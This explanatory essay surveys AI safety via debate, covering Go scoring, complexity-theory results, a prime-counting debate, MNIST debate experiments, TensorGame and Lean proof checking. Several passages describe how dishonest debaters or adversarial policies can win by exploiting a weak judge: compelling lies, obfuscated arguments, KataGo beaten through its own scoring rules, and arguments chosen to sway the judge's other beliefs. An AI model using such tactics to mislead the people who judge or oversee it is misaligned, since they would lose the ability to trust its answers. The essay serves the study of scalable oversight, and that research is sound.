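# Turning open-ended tasks into games with checkable outcomes

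## What makes a task a game that someone can score?

Debate is one of several proposals in AI safety research for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. It is a game in which two AI systems argue over an answer and a judge picks the winner. Many of the questions it is meant for are open-ended tasks, such as designing a house or setting an immigration policy, which have no agreed list of possible answers and no agreed test of success. A board game has both, and proponents hope debate can provide both for some open-ended tasks.

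The usual illustration is Go, a game in which two players place black and white stones on a grid and compete to control more of it. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, starting from random play. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), eight hours of training made it stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, observe that only someone roughly as strong as AlphaZero can judge a move it proposes. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show a countermove, the first can answer it, and the two can play on until the game ends, when a novice can count the score and say who won.

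The novice learns about the original move less directly. Whether a move is best depends on the whole tree of possible continuations, which is far too large to show anyone, and one game follows a single branch. Irving and colleagues treat that branch as evidence about the whole tree, provided that strong players chose the moves. In the same way, an amateur can guess which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game.

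### The parts of a game

A player is whoever chooses the moves and receives the result; Go has two, Black and White. A move is a choice the rules allow a player on their turn. Japan, Korea and China each have their own rules of Go, but programmers often prefer a variant of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which fit into ten short statements. The University of Alberta's *Tromp-Taylor go rules explained* goes through them with examples. Under these rules, a player either passes or places a stone on an empty point, and no placement may recreate an earlier board position.

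The end state is the position at which play stops and the players receive their payoffs. In Go, play stops when both players pass in a row. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point that only their stones can reach. White also receives a bonus, often 7.5 points on the full board, because Black moves first, and the half point makes a draw impossible. A payoff is the value of the result to a player, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Go is a zero-sum game because the two payoffs always sum to zero, so neither player can benefit by helping the other.

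The judge decides who won. A weak judge is a person or AI model less capable than the players, and an end state is checkable if a weak judge can reliably tell who won.

Even in Go, scoring a finished game can take skill. Human players usually stop before capturing every stone they could, and these "dead" stones have to come off the board before the count. Under the American rules, which the British Go Association's *American Go Association Rules* summarises, the players try to agree on which stones are dead and resume play if they cannot. A novice may lack the skill to tell which stones are dead. The Tromp-Taylor rules avoid the problem by counting every stone still on the board, so a player who wants credit for a capture has to carry it out. The two methods can give different scores. In one small example from the University of Alberta, Black wins by 3 points if the players just pass and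 count, and by 6 if they first agree that a white stone is dead.

A scoring rule that a novice can apply may still differ from what people mean by winning. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent left stones in KataGo's territory that a human would have called dead, and induced KataGo to pass too early. It then passed as well and won on the automatic count, in 99.9% of games against a version of KataGo that did not search ahead. KataGo had trained under the same rules, so the losses were genuine.

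In optimal play, neither side could do better by changing its strategy. Nobody knows what optimal play looks like on Go's full 19-by-19 board. In *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki in the Game of Go*, Müller (2024) gave solving the 6-by-6 board as a research goal. KataGo opening books, which their publisher expanded in February 2026, are "possibly approaching optimal" on the 7-by-7 board, but 9-by-9 is much harder.

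This matters for the inference from one game to the whole tree, because even very strong players can be far from optimal. A second opponent that Wang and colleagues trained beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, at settings where KataGo outplays any human, but that opponent loses to amateurs. A novice watching such a game would correctly name the winner but wrongly conclude that the winner plays better Go. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried three defences, and newly trained attackers got past all of them. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the debate proposal, Amodei and Irving concede that debaters trained through self-play are not guaranteed to reach optimal play.

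### Four conditions

Go works as a model because it meets four conditions:

1. The rules fix the legal answers and moves in advance. Every empty point is a possible move unless the rules forbid it, and no player can invent a new kind of move halfway through.
2. Play is certain to stop. Each of the 361 points is black, white or empty, which allows about 10^172 arrangements. No arrangement may recur, so the game must eventually run out, though in practice the players pass long before that.
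3. The payoffs are opposed. One player's win is the other's loss.
4. The judge can reliably tell who won.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) applies the same structure to players who exchange arguments, in what it calls a debate game. The designer of a debate game generally cannot change the possible states of the world and their probabilities, the available questions and answers, the experiments a judge can run to learn about the world, or the measure of how far an answer deviates from the truth. For many questions, that measure is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one. The designer chooses the question, its legal answers, the language the debaters use, the arguments they may make at each point, the condition that ends the dialogue, how an experiment is selected, and the payoffs.

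Both debaters see the question and the true state of the world, then pick their answers simultaneously. They take turns making arguments until the termination condition holds. The judge then runs one experiment. The dialogue and the experiment's result determine the first debater's payoff, which is between −1 and 1, and the second debater gets the negative of that payoff. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, with ties broken at random. Kovařík and Carey call the distance between this outcome and the truth the debate error.

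The payoff depends on what the judge heard and checked, while the error depends on how the world is, and the definition does not make the two agree. They call a debate truth-promoting only if optimal play always brings the error to zero, and they spend the rest of their analysis looking for cases where it does.

They offer four example questions. The table sets each against the four conditions.

| Question | Legal answers and moves fixed in advance? | Certain to stop? | Opposed payoffs? | Can the judge tell who won? |
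|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the solution of this system of equations? | Yes: values for the unknowns | Yes, once someone substitutes the values | Yes, if the debaters give different answers and one is right | Yes, by arithmetic |
| Which restaurant should I visit tonight? | Answers yes, arguments no | With a cap on rounds | If the designer sets them so | Only in part: menus help, but dinner tests one restaurant |
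| Which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial? | Answers yes, arguments no | With a cap on rounds | If the designer sets them so | No: people disagree about what counts as a benefit |
| Who wins this Go match? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by counting |

Kovařík and Carey stress the last column. With the equations and the Go match, it is easy to establish who won, so the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. But a misleading argument about the restaurant or the immigration policies may let a compelling lie beat the correct answer.

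A designer can largely meet the other three conditions by listing the possible answers, capping the number of rounds and splitting a fixed prize. But rules can't enable a judge to recognise the better immigration policy. The judge also has to do some of the work that the rules appear to do. Kovařík and Carey point out that software can stop a debater from repeating a sentence, but only a judge can stop them from making the same point in new words. Software can also end a debate after a set number of rounds, but it takes a judge to notice that nobody is saying anything relevant.

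### Problems that gain structure along the way

The question of what gives a task this kind of structure is much older than AI debate. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the first AI researchers, listed six marks of a well-structured problem. He had in mind a single solver with no opponent. First, there is a definite test for any proposed solution and a mechanical way to apply it. Second, the solver can represent the starting point, the goal and every state in between. Third, it can represent the legal moves from one state to another. Fourth, it can represent any knowledge it might gain while working. Fifth, if the problem involves acting on the physical world, the solver's picture of what each action does is completely accurate. Sixth, all of this takes only a practical amount of computation. A problem is ill-structured to the extent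 that it lacks these marks.

The requirement that computation be practicable rules out even chess. "Best move" has an exact meaning, but no player can compute it, so a chess program maximises a rough estimate of a position's value and learns from the opponent's replies how good the estimate was. Simon concluded that chess is well structured while a player considers a single move but ill-structured over a whole game. Chess and Go can be ill-structured for the players and still be scored, because a spectator can use the rules to tell who won. Simon asked whether the solver can apply the test at each step, whereas debate needs only a judge who can apply one at the end.

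Simon's main example of an ill-structured problem was designing a house. The architect begins with no definite test of a good design and no defined range of possible ones (Simon's list of conceivable materials includes ice and camel's hides). During the work, the architect thinks of a series of things to settle. The house needs a floor plan and a structure, the structure needs utilities, and the utilities include heating. By the time the architect reaches the heating system, there is an indoor temperature to maintain, a lowest expected outdoor temperature, and a figure for how fast the walls lose heat. Designing the heating system is therefore a well-structured problem, though it did not exist when the work began. Simon found the same pattern in an account of how the British navy designed battleships in the early twentieth century. The admirals stated in general terms the speed, armour and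 guns they wanted, and some fourteen departments turned these into specific engineering tasks.

The method can fail because the pieces interact. A later decision can undo an earlier one, so the finished house may violate a requirement it met at an earlier stage, perhaps without the architect noticing.

Simon thought the boundary between the two kinds of problem was vague and fluid, and expected AI to handle both with broadly the same methods. This is encouraging for open-ended tasks, because a missing test of success may emerge partway through. But the first condition requires rules that fix every legal answer and move at the outset, and such rules can't account for a consideration that nobody thought of until the work was half done. Much of the work of designing a house consists of finding such considerations.

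### Is debating people a different kind of contest?

In *An autonomous debating system*, Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) say that there is no single agreed measure of who won a debate. They had spent years at IBM building Project Debater, a machine that debates people aloud. In its public debut in February 2019, it argued for subsidising preschool against Harish Natarajan, a champion debater. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained more votes would win. Beforehand, 79% favoured the subsidy and 13% opposed it, so Project Debater could win over at most 21% of the audience, while Natarajan could win over up to 87%. Slonim and colleagues give this imbalance as one reason to distrust audience votes, along with the influence of personal opinion.

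"An autonomous debating system" argues that the games AI had already mastered, from draughts to Go, lie in a "comfort zone" that debate falls outside, for four reasons. Games have a clear winner, so a program can learn from its results. Their moves are clearly defined, and a program can often score each one objectively. A program may win a game with tactics that no human can interpret, but a debater can hardly win over an audience that cannot follow the argument. Finally, developers had large stores of structured data for many of these games, such as complete games between humans, but nothing comparable for debates. The paper adds that even a perfect oracle for naming the winner would not have made the game-solving methods of the time work for debate, because nobody could list the possible moves or encode the "board".

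Some of these reasons have held up better than others. The shortage of data was an engineering obstacle, and the need to be understood is arguably an advantage if the aim is to let people supervise a machine. The lack of a clear winner and the lack of a fixed set of moves are more serious, because they violate the fourth and first conditions respectively, and better debaters would not fix them.

AI systems can now beat expert humans at persuasion at least, although Slonim and colleagues also wrote that humans still prevailed in debate. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader discussed a British policy question by text with a member of the public, with no opponent present, and the score was the change in that person's agreement on a 0–100 scale.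 Compared with a neutral chat, the debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Much of the AI's advantage came from writing more text. It still led by 4.1 points after the debaters were coached, but the lead vanished when the experimenters limited the AI to messages of human length at human typing speed. Anyone can identify the winner of such a contest from the scores, but the scores don't measure whether the policy was good.

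## How does debate turn a hard question into a game a weak judge can score?

The persuaders in that contest faced no opponent, so nobody objected if they said something false. In debate, each player has an opponent who gains by objecting. Irving and colleagues describe the game in five steps:

1. Both players see the question.
2. Each player states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The players take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
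4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each player tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge follows a plain-language instruction, such as to favour whoever said "the most useful true thing". The game is mainly for training the players. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer.

The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a player who expects a capable opponent does best to give a true answer at step 2. Both players may choose the same answer, so nobody has to defend the weaker side, as someone must in a school debating competition. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as something to test separately for each kind of question and judge.

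### One line of argument

The paper's main example is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them resigns because they can't think of anything that would change the judge's mind.

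The debate doesn't end when the judge feels certain. After Bob's opening answer, the judge may have forgotten about the passport and thought Bali was obviously right. After Alice's objection, a judge who had never heard of the expedited service may have thought Alaska was obviously right.

If the judge could correctly compare any two destinations, two statements would be enough. Bob wins if he can name somewhere better than Alice's choice, so she can only win by naming the best destination. Bob searches through all the alternatives, so the judge only has to make one comparison.

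When a comparison depends on facts the judge lacks, the debate has to go further. A full discussion would cover Bali's beaches, Alaska's pleasant summers, the time of year, and Hawaii, which is warm and needs no passport for an American. Each point has replies, and those replies have their own, forming a tree. As in Go, the players follow only one branch. Alice raises the objection to Bali that she expects to hold up best. If Bob can defeat it, he could have defeated the others too, because otherwise she would have chosen one of those. If both play optimally, whoever wins the branch would also win if the whole tree were examined.

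Debate only works this way if the players stick to their answers. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday, Bob counters with Bali, and Alice replies, "Wait, no...Hawaii!" Irving and colleagues say that Bob should then win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. Hawaii may well be the best holiday, but Alice could have said so at the start. If she could change her answer without penalty, she could open with a weak one and switch whenever Bob exposed it, and the judge couldn't decide the debate from a single branch.

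Irving and colleagues admit that this is unnatural, since people in a good discussion learn from each other and change their minds. But they are concerned with players at the end of training, who should already be using their best answers and arguments. For the same reason, a player can win by exposing one flaw, even if the opponent made several other good points. Competitive debaters, by contrast, lose marks for leaving any argument unanswered. A human judge may find the single-flaw rule hard to follow, and keep believing a player's most moving point after the opponent has shown that a lesser one was misleading.

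### How far can the judge's reach extend?

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to estimate how much a debate could add to a judge's abilities. Complexity theory is the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Theorists use polynomial time as a rough standard for what is feasible. An exponential number of steps, such as 2^n for an input of length n, quickly becomes infeasible as n grows.

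They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H, that reads the question q and whatever the players have written, and outputs true or false. In the formulas below, ∃x means "there is some x" and ∀y means "for every y".

| What the judge hears | Formula | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | H(q) | P |
| One proposed solution | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| A proposal and one reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
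| Polynomially many statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

A judge H working alone can answer only the questions it can solve itself, such as adding up a column of figures. If a player, Alice, can propose a solution, H only has to check it. H can then judge an answer to a large sudoku, because a completed grid is easy to check even when the puzzle is hard to solve. Adding an opponent, Bob, extends the game to questions where a proposal has to survive every objection. Alice wins if she can make a proposal x for which H says "true" whatever reply y Bob chooses.

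The last formula extends this to a full debate. It means that Alice has a winning strategy, so she can choose an opening statement and then respond to whatever Bob says in a way that makes H output "true" at the end. If the formula is false, Bob has a winning strategy.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Debate fits this class because a computer can work out who should win by exploring the tree of possible debates one branch at a time, erasing each branch when it finishes. It needs memory for only one branch, though the search may take exponentially long. Conversely, a standard textbook result turns any PSPACE problem into a formula of this kind. Irving and colleagues conclude that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right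 answer.

The mathematics is much older than the proposal. In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer (1981) studied a machine with two kinds of branching step. One kind succeeds if at least one of its continuations succeeds, and the other only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly the problems an ordinary machine can solve in polynomial space. *Checking generalized debates with small space and randomness* (Demirci and Say, 2012) describes the same machine as a judge reading a debate between a prover and a refuter. In 1997, Feige and Kilian studied refereed games, in which two competing players can communicate privately with the judge. According to *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*, these games cover everything solvable in exponential time if the players may take polynomially many turns, and everything solvable in polynomial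 space if they take one turn each, simultaneously.

Two competing players can handle a question that depends on human judgement, because one of them can point to a single judgement and ask the judge to check it. In 1992, Adi Shamir proved that a single untrusted player can convince a polynomial-time judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem, provided that the judge can toss coins and ask questions. But Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that Shamir's method needs a problem with an exact mathematical definition. It fails if some steps depend on a black box, meaning something that returns answers without revealing how it reached them. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, so the method doesn't help much here.

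### Counting primes by argument

One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. In a small version, Alice claims there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). At each turn she has to split the disputed range in half and say how many primes are in each half. Bob then chooses the half whose count he thinks is wrong.

| Disputed range | Alice's total | Alice's split | True split | Bob chooses |
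|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | Neither is prime | 15 |

The judge checks that each pair of numbers adds up to the total above it, then tests whether 15 is prime. Because 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. A decomposition splits a claim into smaller claims whose truth settles whether the original is true. The debate stops at the final claim, "15 is prime", which the judge checks directly.

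Alice could have put her error somewhere else, but she couldn't have removed it. Her counts for the two halves have to add up to her total, so if the total is wrong, at least one of those counts is wrong too. If she had said six and given the true counts throughout, any choice Bob made would have led to a true final claim, and she would have won.

Doubling the range adds only one round. A debate over the number of primes up to 2^200 would take 200 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for computing the count directly would take roughly 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. But the game reduces only the judge's work. To defend an honest answer, Alice needs to know the exact counts, and to expose a false one, Bob needs to know which half is wrong.

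### What the theorem takes for granted

Irving and colleagues present the link to PSPACE as an analogy, and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in that class. The theorem assumes that:

- the judge is right about every final claim;
- the players have unlimited computing power;
- both of them play optimally;
- someone has fixed the question in advance, precisely enough to give the judge an exact test.

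A judge who thinks that 15 is prime would declare Alice the winner and accept her false total of seven. Narrowing the dispute leaves the judge only a small question to decide, but the result of the whole debate then depends on that answer. Researchers have since measured how often human and AI judges reach the right verdict, though in much messier debates.

Unlimited computing power matters because an honest player may need an enormous amount. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that the 2018 protocol works for players without computational limits. Players with limits may face obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly find. Much of the later theory is an attempt to deal with these arguments.

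Irving and colleagues describe one way training could keep missing optimal play. Both players learn to be honest, and with no lies left to expose, they forget how to expose them. One player then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier versions of the players sometimes prevents such cycles.

A fixed question is perhaps the hardest requirement to meet outside mathematics. The theorem starts from a problem, with a judge chosen to suit it. With people, the judge comes first, and optimal play leads to whatever answer that judge's reactions favour. This makes no difference for prime counting, because anyone who can add and test a number for primality can be the judge. For the holiday, "best" means only what the judge would prefer after hearing the arguments, which may be acceptable for a holiday but is less so for a choice between two immigration policies.

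The theorem also covers only the verdict. A player with several winning arguments may choose the one that most influences the judge's beliefs about something else, as Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*.

### When chance enters

The halving trick also works for simulations. Suppose a program can compute each state of a physical system from the one before, and the question is what state the system will be in after a huge number of steps. Alice gives the final state and the midpoint state. Bob says which half contains an error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step, which the judge checks.

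This method fails if the steps involve chance. Suppose the simulation is 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, and Alice reports 1,000 heads. Bob can't point to a wrong step, since each toss could have come up heads. A dishonest player can choose random results that are each plausible but almost impossible together. Irving and colleagues considered fixing all the random numbers as part of the question, which would restore the theorem. But they doubted that practical systems could learn to predict the results, especially for chaotic processes like the weather, and they left the problem open.

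Brown-Cohen and colleagues solved a version of it in 2023 by no longer letting Alice choose the noise. At each step, she states the probability of the next result. A copy of each player then supplies a number between 0 and 1, without communicating with the other copy. The players add the two numbers and drop any whole part. For example, if Alice gives heads a probability of 0.5 and the numbers are 0.83 and 0.41, the sum is 1.24, which leaves 0.24. The toss is heads because 0.24 is below 0.5. As long as one of the numbers is truly random, the result is too, and neither player can control it.

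Alice could still lie about the probability, so Bob may stop the debate at any step and ask the judge to check it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system reviewing studies on caffeine and learning. The system leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in that study. If its opponent objects, actual raters examine the study, and the system wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

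The guarantee holds only if small errors in the individual probabilities do not build up into a large change in the final answer. The number of human judgements the protocol needs grows with the square of the answer's sensitivity to these errors, so the protocol may save nothing for a computation in which every small error matters.

### Experiments with pictures

Language models in 2018 were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The players saw the whole image, while the judge saw only a few pixels. The players' extra information stood in for greater ability.

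The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its non-black pixels, chosen at random. One player had to name the true digit and the other a false one, and they then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge then decided which of the two digits better fitted the revealed pixels. A search program played both sides, trying 10,000 continuations before every move with full access to the judge, so play was fairly close to optimal.

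The players could choose which pixels to reveal but could not alter them. Irving and colleagues consider a rule like this essential, because debating whether a coin landed heads is pointless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In one game, the digit was a 5 and the liar claimed it was a 6. The liar revealed pixels along the curve at the bottom, which the two digits share. The honest player answered with pixels from the top right, where most 6s are blank, and won.

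They also tried a version in which the liar didn't have to name a digit, and won if the judge picked any wrong digit. The table gives the judge's accuracy on random pixels, then the honest player's win rate, averaged over who moved first.

| Pixels | Judge with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

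Commitment made a large difference because the honest player then knew which digit to argue against. A liar who hadn't committed could wait to see which pixels appeared and steer the judge towards whichever wrong digit those pixels fit. With four pixels and no commitment, an honest player who moved first won only 51.0% of the time, hardly better than the judge did with random pixels.

The rise from 59.4% to 88.9% somewhat overstates what the arguing achieved, because the judge chose among ten digits when it saw random pixels but only between two after both players committed. In the version without commitment, the judge still chose among all ten, and the gain with six pixels was 15 points. However, the scoring in the committed version favored the liar, since the experimenters played a separate contest for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of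 them worked.

Most of the lies that worked were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that these lies were hard to refute because the rules let players reveal only non-black pixels. The best way to show that a digit isn't an 8 is to reveal a black pixel where an 8 would be white.

A second game used people and ordinary language. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, but the judge doesn't. They can say anything, true or false, but each may reveal only one pixel. Alice, who is honest, says the middle of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob says the animal is a dog and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. To defend his lie, Bob has to make more and more claims about the picture, until he and Alice disagree about a particular pixel and Alice reveals it.

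One pixel can test many claims because the threat of revealing it is usually enough. If Alice states a pixel's colour falsely, Bob can win by revealing that pixel, so not revealing it in effect concedes the point. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player tended to win informal games at OpenAI. They usually limited how fast the judge could ask questions, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed and consistent lie takes effort. They published no win rates for this game.

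### How much must the judge read?

In the theorem, the judge may read the whole debate, which could be far too long for a person. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995; first presented in 1993) had already shown that this isn't always necessary. Condon and her colleagues imagined a voter too busy to hear more than a few moments of a debate between two candidates. They proved that, if the candidates use the right format, a judge can decide any PSPACE problem, with a small chance of error, by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the debate is.

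*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) removes the randomness. It defines debate query complexity as the fewest bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly every time. Its count includes the bits of the question as well as those of the debate, unlike that of Condon and colleagues.

The main technique is cross-examination. Suppose the answer comes from a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two input bits into one output bit. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the gate's number, its output bit and its two input bits. For a circuit with about a million gates, the number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 in all. For a trillion gates, the judge would read only about 43.

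The same trick can shorten other debates. After the players finish, Alice writes out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict, and Bob points to a step he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step instead of doing the whole computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this method to show that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the amount the judge has to read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length. They also prove that the judge can't do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge has to read at least about 20 bits.

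This technique reduces the judge's work by giving more of it to the players. Alice has to write a transcript as long as the computation, and the result again assumes players with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open question whether debates between real language models show anything similar. The technique also needs an argument whose steps the judge can check one at a time. A judge can understand a single gate in a circuit on its own, but may not understand a sentence from the middle of a legal argument. Irving and colleagues noted in 2018 that a judge who sees only a few statements at a time is just as powerful in theory, but they suspected that people judging this way would make more mistakes.

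### Can the players learn to win?

The theorem shows that a winning strategy exists, but training has to find it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier theory mostly ignored this problem by assuming that the players know how the judge decides. In their model, the players know only a set of rules that the judge might be using. They face a series of questions and hear the judge's verdict after each debate, but never learn the correct answer. A mistake is a round in which the first player, the Proposer, gives a wrong answer.

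One example has a single question with two possible answers, and two arguments the Proposer can use. If the Proposer uses the decisive argument, the judge picks the correct answer whatever the opponent says. If it uses the other, the judge picks whichever answer the opponent names. At the start, the Proposer doesn't know which argument is decisive or which answer is correct, so it guesses both.

Suppose the opponent always agrees with the Proposer. With probability 1/4, the Proposer starts with the wrong answer and the useless argument. The opponent agrees and the judge accepts the answer, so the Proposer wins and has no reason to change anything. It then gives the wrong answer in every round, so on average the pair is wrong in at least a quarter of rounds, however long they play.

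If the opponent's goal is to minimise losses in the worst case, never objecting counts as optimal, because any opponent loses every round against a Proposer who always uses the decisive argument with the correct answer. Lechner and colleagues instead propose minimising regret, meaning the losses that the opponent could have avoided. An opponent with this goal objects every time, and the expected number of mistakes is at most 1.5, however many rounds they play.

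Even that isn't always enough. In another of their examples, opponents who minimise regret can still be wrong in half of all rounds, while two players who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake. Lechner and colleagues take this as a reason to study cooperative training, where the players share the aim of finding the right answer. These examples are artificial and don't show that real debaters would fail in the same way, but they do show that playing optimally against a known judge is a different problem from learning successfully from an unknown one.

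Learning also makes the judge's errors more harmful. When a learner is shown the answers and a few are wrong, each wrong answer typically causes about one extra mistake. Lechner and colleagues prove that wrong verdicts can do much more damage when players learn through debate. If the players would make at most d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts can lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times d, so a judge who is rarely wrong may train players who are wrong much more often.

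## Which open-ended tasks have been given a checkable end, and what was lost?

An automatic check can replace a fallible judge when the task allows it. The search for faster ways to multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) is probably the clearest case. Mathematicians had worked on it for decades, by hand and by computer, with no list of candidate methods to choose from. In *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022) turned the search into a single-player game called TensorGame and trained AlphaTensor, a program built on AlphaZero, to play it.

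### Clearing a table of numbers

Multiplying two 2-by-2 matrices in the usual way takes eight multiplications, because each of the four entries in the answer is a sum of two products. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that needs only seven. The entries of a matrix can themselves be matrices, so the method can be applied repeatedly, and the saving compounds as the matrices grow.

The state of TensorGame is a three-dimensional table. For 2-by-2 matrices it has 64 cells, one for each combination of an entry of the first matrix, an entry of the second and an entry of the answer. A cell starts at 1 if that entry of the answer includes the product of the other two entries and at 0 if it doesn't, so the game starts with eight 1s.

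Each move stands for one multiplication. The player chooses three short lists of whole numbers, u, v and w. The lists u and v say how to combine the entries of each matrix before multiplying, and w says which entries of the answer the product goes into. The program then updates the table:

new table = old table − u ⊗ v ⊗ w

Here ⊗ means multiplying every number in one list by every number in the others. The game ends when every cell is 0, because the moves then add up to exactly the products the answer requires.

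The usual method clears one 1 per move and finishes in eight moves. Strassen's method can open with a move that multiplies (a₁ + a₄) by (b₁ + b₄) and adds the product to both the top-left and bottom-right entries. This clears two of the 1s but puts −1 in six cells that held 0. The other six moves clear the rest.

The player loses one point per move, so Strassen's method scores −7 and the usual one −8. A cap on moves guarantees that the game ends. A player who reaches the cap with nonzero numbers still in the table loses further points, based on an upper limit on how many more moves would be needed to clear it.

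Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices by using Strassen's trick twice takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaTensor found a way that takes 47, though only in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. In ordinary arithmetic, it reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply a 4-by-5 matrix by a 5-by-5 matrix from 80 to 76. It also found more than 14,000 distinct ways to multiply 4-by-4 matrices with 49 multiplications, where mathematicians had known only Strassen's.

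Very little was lost in this conversion. An empty table proves that a method works. But it doesn't prove that the method uses the fewest possible multiplications, and in 2022 nobody knew that minimum even for 3-by-3 matrices. The rules also exclude some methods, because the player can use only a fixed set of coefficients, such as the whole numbers from −2 to 2. And the method with the fewest multiplications may not be the fastest on a real chip. Fawzi and colleagues could address that by including measured running time in the reward.

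Applied repeatedly to N-by-N matrices, AlphaTensor's 47-step method takes a number of operations that grows as N^2.778. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent is exactly 2.25. This settles how the number of operations grows for very large matrices, but not how few multiplications a pair of 4-by-4 matrices needs. TensorGame could never have ruled out a lower exponent, because failing to find a shorter game doesn't prove that none exists.

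### Proofs that a computer can referee

Proving a theorem can also be a game, as Leo de Moura describes in *Lean* (2026). He is the chief architect of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. In the game, the player starts with a formal statement to prove. Each move applies a "tactic", which replaces the statement with simpler ones, and the game ends when nothing is left to prove.

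A small program called the kernel then checks every step against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found with the aid of Claude and announced in November 2026. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code, too long for any person to read in full, but within a day the non-profit that develops Lean had run the checker and declared full confidence in the proof. The kernel is reliable even though it has no mathematical insight.

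The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about two quantities with almost identical formulas. The determinant of a 2-by-2 matrix is ad − bc, and the permanent is ad + bc. There are efficient ways to compute the determinant of a large matrix, and the conjecture is that there are none for the permanent. Anthropic's proof passed three independently written checkers, according to Root.cz.

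To state the conjecture in Lean, someone has to define in code what a computation is, how to measure its size and what counts as efficient. If one of these definitions is wrong, the proof could be valid but prove something else. According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic acknowledges in its documentation that Lean checks the statements in the formal files but doesn't establish that they capture everything in the paper. People still have to compare the definitions with the original question, though this is far less work than checking the proof.

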